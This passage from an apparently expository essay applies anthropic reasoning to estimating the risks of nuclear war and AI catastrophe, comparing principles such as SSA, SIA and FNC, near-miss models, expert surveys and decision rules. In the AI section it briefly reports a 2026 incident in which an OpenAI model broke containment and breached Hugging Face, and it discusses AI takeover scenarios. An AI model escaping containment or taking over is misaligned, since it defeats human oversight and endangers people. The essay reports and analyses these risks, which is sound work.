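FNC matches SIA and ordinary updating only while duplicates of you are improbable. In a universe so large that someone with your exact memories would almost certainly exist even if most civilisations destroyed themselves, survival is no longer evidence about the catastrophe rate under FNC.

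The change is gradual. Suppose again that a Cold War is either very dangerous on every planet or fairly safe on every planet, so that there are 90 times as many survivors if it is safe. Let λ be the expected number of people with your exact memories in the safe case. The expected number in the dangerous case is λ/90. The chance that at least one such person exists is 1 − e^(−λ) in the safe case and 1 − e^(−λ/90) in the dangerous one. The ratio of the two gives the odds:

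| Expected number of people with your memories, if wars are fairly safe | Odds for low danger under FNC |
|---|---|
| Far below 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 1 | 57 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

In a vast universe, FNC gives the same result as SSA with a time-indexed class, because under FNC your only evidence is that somebody like you survived somewhere. Neal admits that the problem extends well beyond catastrophe rates, since a scientist who used FNC in an infinite universe could learn nothing from an experiment.

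Neal leaves such universes out of the calculation and estimates how large they would have to be. If each of the brain's 100 billion neurons stored a single bit, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. Under generous assumptions, the observable universe has room for about 10⁴² observers. A universe with a good chance of containing your double would therefore have to be larger than the observable universe by a factor close to 10 to the power of 30 billion.

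Such a universe may still exist, so Neal calls his restriction an interim solution. He doubts that questions about our own region could depend on whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast, and notes that everyone ignores infinity in daily life. This is reasonable practical advice, but it limits FNC as a general principle, because FNC's answers about Earth should not depend on what lies trillions of light years away. SIA has a related problem. On both hypotheses, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people with your evidence, so comparing the totals gives no answer. Comparing the numbers within equally large regions would restore the 90 to 1 ratio, but that requires an extra rule.

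Armstrong raises a different objection to FNC in *Anthropics*. Suppose there is either one copy of you or ten, with equal probability, and the copies start with identical memories. FNC gives even odds, because somebody with your memories exists in both cases. Each copy then watches its own series of coin tosses. The odds on ten copies are about 2 to 1 after one toss, about 6 to 1 after three, and almost 10 to 1 after ten. Every sequence of heads and tails has this effect, so you know before the first toss which way your beliefs will move. If the copies later forget the tosses, the odds move back toward even.

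This is a serious flaw in a rule for updating beliefs, and Isaacs and colleagues found the same one in Compartmentalized Conditionalization. It needn't worry an assessor who follows Neal's restriction, since it arises only when exact copies exist. The other principles don't handle copying well either. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong imagines a coin toss that decides whether someone copies you immediately or a minute later. During that minute, SIA gives odds of 2 to 1 that the copying was immediate. Afterwards it gives even odds, a change you could also predict. Under SSA, you could change the odds on a past coin toss by pulling a lever that creates more copies of you if the coin landed heads.

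Some readers replied that the shift under SIA is harmless, because you lose information when someone copies you. Before the minute is up you know you aren't a late copy, but afterwards you might be one. Armstrong answered that the copies remember everything the original knew, and concluded that probabilities stop making sense when there are several copies of the same person.

Thomas, by contrast, accepts that duplicates should count. If the larger future contained a million groups of people with the same experiences as everyone in the smaller one, Thomas would be extremely confident in the larger future, even though its known chance is only 1/2. Thomas finds this the least satisfying part of the theory, but notes that it makes no difference to an ordinary coin toss, as long as the toss doesn't affect how many duplicates you have.

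Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, rejects the assumption behind all these calculations that there is a correct way to divide your belief among the people you might be. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake up without an alarm and don't know the time, you are uncertain about how long a certain person slept. Biology determines that, and your belief should reflect it. But if you and an exact duplicate both exist, and you know every physical fact about both, no further process determined which of them you would be. Adlam argues that nothing then makes one set of probabilities more rational than another.

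In Adlam's view, bets don't settle the disagreement between the principles, because the odds you use only reflect which copies of yourself you care about. Suppose someone makes five copies of you and assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy is fed in proportion to its number while unconscious, and then has to bet on which number it has. The copies should all bet on 1 if you want as many of them as possible to win, but on 10 if you care more about the heavier ones.

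Adlam concludes that learning which duplicate you are should never change your beliefs about what the world is like, and applies this scepticism to the doomsday argument. But Adlam's argument is strongest for exact duplicates, and people born early and late in human history have different memories. By Adlam's own definition, that makes their case at least partly one of ordinary uncertainty. Adlam assumes that the doomsday argument involves uncertainty purely about which person you are, but allows that someone could show otherwise.

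If Adlam is right, SSA and SIA both go beyond what reason can support, but an assessor can still learn from the Cold War. The survival of Earth's people is a fact about one planet that an outsider could describe without knowing who anyone there is, so an ordinary update on it gives odds of 90 to 1.

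## Applying the method to nuclear war and AI

Asteroids have hit Earth at a fairly steady rate for hundreds of millions of years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years and capable AI systems for far less time. The danger from either technology can change within months, because it depends on what governments and companies do. Either could also kill enormous numbers of people while leaving many survivors.

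A short record limits what an assessor can learn from survival, even if she counts it as evidence. The years without a nuclear war since 1945 favour a constant annual risk of 1% over one of 5% by about 26 to 1, so they are good evidence against very high rates. But they favour a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 2 to 1.

### Near misses and escalation

An assessor can learn more from the nuclear record by separately estimating how often near misses happen and how likely a near miss is to escalate into war. Near misses leave plenty of witnesses. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Cuban missile crisis and a mistaken missile alert in Hawaii. It also describes 14 scenarios for how a war could begin, some with a deliberate first strike and others with a false alarm.

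Suppose there have been ten near misses and no war. With a uniform prior on the chance that a near miss escalates to war, the posterior mean is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/12. Ten near misses in about 80 years is one every eight years, so the risk of war is 1/8 × 1/12, or about 1% per year.

This figure hardly depends on which incidents she counts. If she counts all 60, near misses happen 0.75 times a year, but her estimate of the chance that one escalates falls to 1/62, so the yearly risk is 1.2%. Counting more near misses barely changes the risk because each one that ended peacefully is also evidence that such incidents rarely escalate. The method's weakness is that its answer comes mostly from the uniform prior and the length of the record. If she starts instead with a prior proportional to (1 − q)¹⁸, where q is the chance of escalation, her average estimate of q begins at 5% and falls to 1/30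 after ten near misses, which makes the yearly risk only 0.4%.

The calculation also treats every near miss as equally dangerous, but historians disagree about how dangerous each one was. Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues, who argue that many incidents came quite close to war, and Tertrais, who argues that none since 1945 did. In some accounts of the incident on Arkhipov's submarine, the captain ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov stopped him, while in others the captain never came close to a launch. Because of these disagreements, Baum and colleagues give no overall probability of war.

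The chance of escalation also depends on who advises the leaders. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) quotes an account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks backed whatever seemed most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves put avoiding nuclear war first.

Intuitive estimates of the risk from single incidents can be implausible when combined. The podcast host Julia Galef told Toby Ord in 2021 that she would have given many near misses about a 25% chance of leading to war, but that with so many near misses, the lack of a war then looked very surprising. At 25% each, the chance of getting through ten independent near misses without a war is under 6%. Galef concluded that her estimates might be wrong, and Ord agreed that it is easy to get such estimates wrong.

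*Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion of that exchange, asks why neither of them mentioned the anthropic shadow. One participant replied that survivors should look for the least improbable explanation of their survival. Ordinary updating supports this reply. If each near miss had a 1% chance of escalating, ten peaceful outcomes would be about 16 times as probable as they would be with a 25% chance, so Galef was right to doubt her figures.

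### Published estimates of nuclear risk

*Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reports that in 2008 Martin Hellman put the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5% per year. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50%, or about 1% per year at a constant rate. The absence of nuclear war in those years is only weak evidence against this estimate, since the estimate implies nearly an even chance of no war.

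For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. They also collected earlier surveys, including one from 1997, the 2005 Lugar Survey of security experts, and a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk.

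| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear war from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war in the past 66 years | About 1% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.05% |
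| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths by 2045 | About 0.05% |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different events, listed in the second column. A single nuclear attack is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The rest of the spread reflects real disagreement, which the record is too short to settle.

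The forecasts also treat the risk as changing over time. The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Experts gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Open Nuclear Network (2026) expects a moderate rise in the risk of escalation if China drops its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. An assessor who averages over the whole period since 1945 will miss such changes, just as she would if she included the Late Heavy Bombardment in an estimate of today's impact rate.

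### Why nuclear war casts little shadow

A war that killed 10 million people would kill about one person in 800, leaving the rest able to record it. Even a far worse war would probably leave survivors who knew about it. For anyone who would have been among those survivors, the absence of such a war from the record is ordinary evidence about how often such wars happen.

The largest possible correction is therefore small. Under ordinary updating, ten near misses without a war give an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a near miss escalates, at the 5% level of likelihood. If an assessor gives survival no weight, and each war would leave nine-tenths of observers alive, the limit rises to 28%.

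The participant in *Nuclear war anthropics* who recommended the least improbable explanation also noted, much as Vassar did, that if the Cold War had really been dangerous, many histories would include a war with survivors. Suppose each of ten near misses had an even chance of causing a war that killed half of humanity. Across all the histories, only about one observer in 58 would find no war in their past.

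Another participant thought that peace should be weaker evidence for a family in Washington, a likely target, than for a family in New Zealand. On this view, the Washington family should distrust the New Zealanders' reports, as they would distrust a drug company that might be hiding bad results. The comparison fails because New Zealanders would have reported a war as readily as they report peace, as would the witnesses who could have survived the first day of a war in 1962.

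### Turchin's overinflated balloon

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) argues that observers should expect to live in fragile conditions. If Earth has escaped sterilising catastrophes mainly by luck, one of them may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Turchin calls this anthropic fragility, and it arises when something has been building up towards a threshold, people push it further in a way that nature never has, and we can't tell from the record where the threshold is.

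The main example is runaway global warming. Turchin puts the threshold between 15 and 45°C of warming on a naive reading of the past, then lowers it by a factor of ten, to between 1.5 and 4.5°C, by assuming that the planet grows proportionally more fragile as its remaining habitable time shrinks. That factor does not come from a climate model, so the result is only as strong as the argument for an anthropic shadow.

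Turchin concedes that SIA weakens this case. Imagine one universe in which half of all Earth-like planets explode every 100 million years, and another in which half explode every 200 million. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has about six million times as many living planets, so we should expect to live there. (Turchin gives 500 million, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

The reply is that dangerous planets may have been far more common initially. If 10,000 planets each had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving and ten were certain to survive, about 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones would remain, so an observer would probably live on a dangerous one. This is correct, but it doesn't require an anthropic shadow. Ordinary updating on survival lowers the odds of being on a dangerous planet by a factor of 100, from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The remaining danger comes from the prior. Turchin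 supports that prior with Tyrrell's computer simulations of planetary climates, in which chance played a significant part in keeping planets habitable. An assessor should weigh these simulations like any other scientific evidence.

Turchin agrees that the anthropic shadow should be weak if many people would survive a nuclear war, but narrows the reference class to "qualified observers", people able to think about the shadow. A war would destroy many universities and perhaps prevent the internet from developing, so few such people would remain. A participant in *Nuclear war anthropics* guessed that a war with a billion deaths would reduce the number of qualified observers tenfold. If so, the 26% limit on the chance of escalation would rise to 78% instead of 28%. But someone who has never heard of the shadow has the same evidence about past wars as someone who has, and Neal's test with paired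 observers counts against a reference class that would make these two people disagree.

Turchin also considers three hypotheses for the median time to a nuclear war: 10, 100 and 1,000 years. The 75 years without a nuclear war count heavily against a median of 10 years. Turchin thinks our position 75 years into the nuclear age also counts against 1,000, because we would then be surprisingly early. Under ordinary updating, 75 years without a nuclear war favour 1,000 years over 100 by about 1.6 to 1. Under SSA, if the same number of observers are born each year until the war, the same evidence favours 100 years by about 2.2 to 1. Turchin's preference for 100 years therefore relies on a doomsday argument, which supports it only weakly at these numbers.

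One part of Turchin's case doesn't depend on anthropic reasoning. When people do something that has never happened in nature, the natural record can't show that it is safe. This is true of many new technologies, whether or not our luck in surviving has biased that record.

### Karlin's catastrophe that saves the future

In the 2025 essay *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin extends the anthropic shadow into the future and claims that it may already be shaping politics. The essay relies on a version of SSA that treats you as a random draw from moments of experience instead of from whole observers. If a world survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, its inhabitants will go on to remember and simulate their past, which won't happen in worlds that die. Karlin infers that we probably live in a world that survives.

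If AGI is also near, dangerous and hard to control, something must delay it. Karlin therefore takes seriously the possibility of a disaster short of extinction before the early 2030s. It could be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or an act of bioterrorism that turns the public against AI. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay AGI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He sees rising international conflict as the kind of trend to expect.

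Karlin admits that the whole theory could be false, and that people in simulations might not be conscious. AGI might also be safe, or so far off that no delay is needed. One reader compared the theory to a belief that God-given psychic powers protect civilisation, and said that a theory that implies we live in a world of prophecy is probably wrong. Another accepted the premises but replied that a five-year delay would add far too few observers to outweigh everyone who lived before the war, and that this would take perhaps a thousand years at roughly our present level of civilisation.

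Karlin's conclusion has a more basic problem under all four principles. Suppose AGI will kill everyone unless a war delays it. The war and the arrival of AGI are both still ahead, so the same people have our evidence today whether or not the war happens. SIA, FNC and ordinary updating therefore give the war no extra probability. SSA with future people in the reference class makes the war less probable, because a long future would make our early position less typical. Karlin's conclusion holds only if surviving worlds create vast numbers of simulated people with our evidence. That depends on whether anyone would run those simulations and whether the people in them would be observers, and rising tension over Taiwan is not evidence of either.

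### Four years with capable AI

For AI, the dispute over survival makes even less difference than it does for nuclear war. Suppose the record begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the yearly rate of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone is either 10% or 1%. Four years without one multiply the odds on the higher rate by

e^(−0.4) / e^(−0.04) ≈ 0.70.

(If 10% and 1% are yearly probabilities instead of continuous rates, the factor is 0.68.) An assessor who starts at even odds ends up giving the higher rate a 41% probability, which lowers her average rate from 5.5% to 4.7%. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about the rate stays at 5.5%. In the Cold War model, the choice between 54.5% and 11% also depended on whether survival counts as evidence.

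Even a factor of 0.70 overstates the evidence, because the risk hasn't been constant. The chatbots of 2022 could hardly have overpowered humanity. Suppose the yearly risk doubled each year from 1.25% to 10% under the pessimistic hypothesis, and was always a tenth as high under the optimistic one. Four safe years then multiply the odds of the pessimistic hypothesis by 0.84. If the danger comes only from systems more capable than today's, the factor is 1, so both sides of the dispute reach the same answer.

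Assessors therefore have to rely on models of how AI could cause a catastrophe, on forecasts, and on incidents that kill nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions one from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Assessors can count such incidents as they would nuclear near misses, but the chance that one escalates will change as the systems become more capable, so harmless breaches by weaker models provide little evidence about how a breach by a stronger one would turn out.

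### Current estimates for AI

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 came from Anthropic's head of alignment science, who in September put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The researcher's post gave the period as the next decade, so the estimate is about 1% per year or more.

Expert panels have mostly forecast less complete disasters. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, which is about two-thirds of the risk from all causes.

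*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave five of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even with practical safeguards. The University of Queensland (2026), which helped run the study, gives the period as five years and defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A costly cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anyone, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

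The widest split is in an older Forecasting Research Institute study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for something like human extinction was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to the survey's *FAQ*.

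| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Older study, concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
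| Older study, sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk can hold this policy view.

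Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages have no data behind them and give guesses false authority. The criticism is fair if people treat the figures as measurements. But a number at least makes clear what someone believes. Williams and colleagues recall that American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that success was likely.

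### Arguments from the number of observers

Forecasters of AI risk seem to make little use of anthropic reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its panel's reasons, forecasters discuss how much time society will have to adapt, whether early disasters would prompt protective measures, and how far AI affects other risks, but they don't mention anthropic arguments. Simpson's estimate of 0.2% per year does depend on an anthropic argument, but it covers catastrophes of every kind.

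Some anthropic arguments could still change an AI forecast far more than four safe years can, and the doomsday argument is the most powerful of these. Suppose an assessor's models give a 1% chance that AI will soon end humanity, after a total of 120 billion people have lived, and a 99% chance that 120 trillion people will eventually live. SSA with all humans in the reference class multiplies the odds of extinction by a thousand, which raises the probability from 1% to 91%. SIA, FNC and ordinary updating leave it at 1%.

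The SSA figure depends on whether AI systems are observers. An AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own, and its members might be able to study the same evidence that we study. If they belong to the reference class, a takeover no longer means a short future:

| Observers in the class after a takeover | Total if AI takes over | Total if humanity survives | Chance of takeover under SSA |
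|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 billion | 120 trillion | 91% |
| AI systems, as many as future humans would have been | 120 trillion | 120 trillion | 1% |
| AI systems, 100 times as many | 12 quadrillion | 120 trillion | 0.01% |

The table leaves out AI systems that live alongside a surviving humanity. Including them would raise both the totals in the third column and the chance of a takeover. An assessor who uses SSA can therefore get almost any answer by changing her assumptions about future minds.

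No agreed test exists for which AI systems would count as observers. If an observer must be conscious, the answer depends on unsettled questions about consciousness. Turchin's qualified observers only have to think about the relevant topic, whether or not they can feel, so an AI that reasons about catastrophe rates might already qualify.

The answer also affects the shadow, because lethality depends on whether any observers remain, human or not. If the AI systems that replaced humanity would be observers, a takeover that killed every human would have a lethality of zero, because those systems could find it in their history. The absence of a takeover from our record would then be evidence even for someone who takes the existence of observers for granted, and everyone would have to accept the factor of 0.70.

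In 2010 Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, made a different argument, based on the fact that we see no civilisations spreading through space. The economist Robin Hanson had inferred from this that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that fills a galaxy must be very hard to pass. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may be behind us, for example if life rarely begins, or it may lie ahead. Grace argued that SIA implies it lies ahead.

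Suppose that out of a billion suitable planets, only one ever produces a civilisation that spreads through space. If the obstacle comes early, only that planet gets as far as we have. If it comes late, a million planets get this far, and all but one of their civilisations then fail. A late obstacle puts a million times as many observers in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one. Our chance of spreading would then be about one in a million.

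This result is uncomfortable for anyone who counts Earth's survival as evidence of low catastrophe rates, because they should also count our arrival as evidence that civilisations arise easily. Earth had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a civilisation on the late hypothesis and a 1 in a billion chance on the early one, so an ordinary update on what happened here gives the same million to one in favour of the late hypothesis. FNC gives the same ratio as long as duplicates are improbable. SSA gives even odds if the reference class contains only observers at our stage, but it also favours a late obstacle if the class includes the members of spreading civilisations and they vastly outnumber everyone else.

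A late obstacle wouldn't have to be a catastrophe, though. Travel between stars may be too difficult, in which case civilisations could last for a very long time at home. AI takeover is a poor candidate for the obstacle, as Grace has noted, because an AI that destroyed its makers could spread through space itself, and we would then expect to see the results. A takeover would explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if the AI stayed at home or soon failed. Nuclear war is also a poor candidate, because its survivors could rebuild and try again.

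## Choosing what to do while the principle is unsettled

An assessor who has estimated a risk under each principle still has to decide what to do about it. She should first work out the best action under each principle. If the same action is best under all of them, she can take it without deciding which principle is correct.

### When the principle changes the decision

Take the three-year world in which the yearly chance of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10. For someone living in the second year, the high rate has a probability of 0.36 under SIA, FNC and ordinary updating, 0.40 under SSA, and 0.50 if she gives survival no weight. If p is that probability, the expected yearly risk is

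p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/10,

which comes to 24.3%, 25.9% or 30.0%.

Suppose she can buy complete protection for the coming year. Buying is worthwhile if the price is less than the expected risk multiplied by the loss she would avoid. Whichever principle is right, she should buy if the price is below 24% of the loss and decline if it is above 30%, so the principle matters only between those two prices. If she is unsure of the price by a factor of two, a more accurate quote will help her more than studying anthropics will.

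These figures treat the expected rate as the chance of extinction this year. Someone who also applies SSA to her forecast gets a higher number because of the doomsday argument. Before anything happens, the chance that this world ends after its second year is 0.17, and the chance that it reaches a third year is 0.53. Under SSA, she divides the first figure by two people and the second by three, which makes her forecast for this year 32.5%. She would therefore pay slightly more than someone who gives survival no weight at all.

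The range of disputed prices can also be much wider. In the Cold War model, it runs from 11% to 54.5% of the loss. Many real programmes could have prices in that range, so she needs a rule for choosing.

### Rules for when the best actions differ

The most obvious rule is to average over the principles, weighting each by her confidence in it. Suppose she gives 60% to the group that includes SIA, FNC and ordinary updating, 20% to SSA, and 20% to the view that survival is no evidence. In the three-year world, the weighted average risk is 25.8%, so she buys protection at any price below that.

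Averaging limits the damage from extreme probabilities. The presumptuous philosopher was almost certain of the more populous theory because he accepted SIA. If he had been only half confident in SIA, and otherwise thought the two theories equally probable, he would have given the populous theory a probability of about 75% and could then have changed his mind after the experiment.

When the stakes are extreme, a principle that an assessor thinks is almost certainly wrong can still dominate her decision. In the example from *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and about 60 billion have been born. If the two futures are equally probable on ordinary evidence, the expected number of people still to come is about 100 trillion under SIA and 340 billion under SSA. Suppose a project would help every future person a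 little, such as by sealing nuclear waste more securely. If the assessor is 99% confident in SSA and 1% confident in SIA, about three-quarters of the project's average value comes from SIA. She could cap the influence of any one principle, but the theory doesn't determine where to set the cap.

A cautious assessor might plan for the worst case, which in the three-year world means paying up to 30%, or 32.5% if she includes the SSA forecast. Because this rule doesn't take into account how confident she is in each principle, the most alarming argument on her list determines her choice, however weak it is. If her other evidence pointed to a yearly risk of 0.02%, adding Simpson's argument for 0.2% would make her willing to pay ten times as much, even if she thought his model was probably wrong. Planning for the worst case also gives no clear answer when protection is itself dangerous. A system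 that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, so there is a frightening worst case whether or not she builds it.

She could instead minimise her largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the result of her action and that of the best action available. Suppose protection costs 27% of the loss. If ordinary updating is right, buying costs her 2.7 points more than declining. If survival is no evidence, declining costs her 3.0 points more than buying. She therefore buys. She would switch to declining at a price of 27.1%, halfway between the lowest and highest estimates of the risk.

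But an option she would never choose can reverse this decision. Suppose someone also offers her a gamble on the danger being low, with an expected cost of 22% under ordinary updating and 40% if survival is no evidence. The gamble is now the best option under ordinary updating, which raises her regret from buying protection to 5 points. The largest regret is 3 points for declining and 13 for the gamble. Under this rule, she should now decline the protection, even though she won't take the gamble and its availability is no evidence about the danger. The rule also gives a far-fetched principle as much weight as a plausible one, as planning for the worst case does.

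The Bostrom test that Crisford used against the anthropic shadow can also shorten the list of principles to choose from. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom counts an anthropic conclusion as scientifically solid if it holds for every reference class a reasonable person could use. He sees the same pattern in ordinary science. Someone with a strange enough prior could look at all our data and still doubt that the Moon is smaller than the Earth, but no reasonable person has such a prior.

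By this standard, some anthropic arguments are much better than others. Almost any reference class supports the conclusion that we are not freak observers, whose experiences arose by chance. The doomsday argument is weak by comparison. People in the distant future may have very different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different hardware, so a reasonable person could leave them out of the reference class. Bostrom therefore thinks nobody is obliged to accept the argument. He adds that it counts more strongly against a vast future population of people very like us than against a vast future population of any kind.

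In the three-year world, Bostrom's test removes the highest estimate of the rate, which SSA gives only with a time-indexed reference class. The expected risk is then between 24.3% and 25.9%, and few decisions will depend on the difference.

However, the test is incomplete because it varies the reference class but not the principle. *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future* (2016) also recommends conclusions that hold for many definitions of a typical observer. It then argues that humans are unlikely to ponder their fate more than ten times as often in the future as in the past, because we are probably not in the first tenth of all such occasions. Someone who uses SIA would reject that argument. People can also disagree about which reference classes are reasonable. A conclusion that depends on the reference class may still be true, so an assessor who discards it could miss a real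 danger.

If the stakes are similar under every principle, the analyst's best course is to drop the conclusions that need an unusual reference class and average over the rest. If one principle accounts for most of the average, she should tell the decision-makers, because they couldn't tell from a single number that they are relying on that principle.

### Choosing policies instead of probabilities

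In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) tries to avoid the dispute by choosing the best policy directly. He starts with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. At each waking, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can decide before the experiment how much she is willing to pay, and she knows that she will act the same way at every waking.

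Suppose she pays x and adds up the gains and losses from all her wakings. The policy is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. Now suppose she thinks of her wakings as separate people and cares about their average welfare. The policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should pay at most 50p. Someone who used SIA to set her probabilities would ordinarily pay the higher price, and someone who used SSA would pay the lower one. But Beauty gave tails a probability of 1/2 in both calculations. The prices differ because she counted welfare differently.

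Even the reference class problem has a counterpart here. If Beauty averages over n other people as well as herself, she should pay at most 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n) pounds. That is 50p when there is nobody else, about 65p when there are ten others, and close to two-thirds of a pound when there are thousands. Widening the group she cares about has the same effect as widening the reference class under SSA. Whom to count is still an open question, but it is now a question about values, which people can at least discuss without a theory of random draws.

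Armstrong reinterprets the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose an event X would ensure a long human future, and an unrelated event Y is equally probable. You can have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. Someone who cares about total welfare is indifferent between them. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the coupon for Y, because X brings a huge population, in which an extra £1 barely raises the average. If X and Y each have a probability of 1/2, and the total population is 200 trillion with X and 200 billion without it, the coupon for Y is worth about 500 times as much to her. She chooses as if she feared extinction, even though she assigns it the same probability as everyone else.

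An assessor can test this approach on a catastrophe-prevention programme in the three-year world. Suppose the people of the second year can pay a cost c to guarantee a third year, which is worth V. At the outset, the world has a 0.70 chance of reaching its second year and a 0.17 chance of reaching it and then ending. On average, a policy of paying therefore costs 0.70c and gains 0.17V. A planner who adds up welfare should adopt it if c is less than 24.3% of V. SIA and ordinary updating give the same limit, but this calculation doesn't require her to estimate how likely she was to find herself in the second year.

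A planner who cares about average welfare behaves much more strangely. Suppose first that the programme can't prevent extinction but would bring relief worth B to the people of the second year if their world is about to end. She divides each gain or loss by the number of people who ever live, which is two if the world ends and three if it doesn't. She should pay if

0.17 × (B − c)/2 is greater than 0.53 × c/3,

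which means up to 32.5% of B. This matches the SSA forecast, so she acts as though extinction were more probable than the known chances imply. But now offer her the programme that prevents extinction. If every life is equally good and extinction would be painless, she should pay nothing for it. A third life as good as the first two leaves the average where it was, and the cost of the programme lowers it.

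Few public agencies would accept that result. An agency that wants to prevent extinction partly for the sake of future people already cares about something close to total welfare, so it will act much as if it accepted SIA. It also inherits from SIA the problem of extreme stakes that arose with averaging, because a planner who adds up welfare may let a slim chance of an enormous population outweigh everything else. Armstrong accepts the parallel with SIA. In his version of the presumptuous philosopher, a philosopher who cares about total welfare bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong considers this no odder than any other case in which a large benefit outweighs a small probability.

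The theory is less complete when the decision-makers are not identical. Armstrong wants them to look for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. Suppose two versions of Beauty each have an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. If both believe they will choose alike at any price outside a certain 5p range, they will. People who differ more may disagree about how to divide the gains from acting together, and Armstrong leaves that problem unsolved. The problem would matter to an assessor who thought similar assessors on other planets were making the same choice, but it doesn't affect a programme on Earth alone.

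### Whether bets can settle the dispute

Some philosophers hope to find the right principle by asking which ones lead to bad bets. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that the answer depends on which decision theory you use. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your action would cause, while under evidential decision theory you also consider what it would be evidence for. Beauty's choice at one waking doesn't cause her to make the same choice at the other, but it is strong evidence that she will.

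Briggs tests each combination with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 and follows causal decision theory. On Sunday she takes a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A tiny bonus makes each bet better than fair. She ends up $5 worse off either way, because on heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 but loses $10 twice.

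Evidential decision theory would save her. She would realise that accepting the second bet on tails means accepting it twice, so she stands to lose $20, and she would refuse. But if she follows evidential decision theory and also gives heads a probability of 1/3, she counts the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in her stakes. A different pair of bets then costs her $5 whichever way the coin lands. Briggs's results for the four combinations are:

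| | Heads has a probability of 1/2 | Heads has a probability of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
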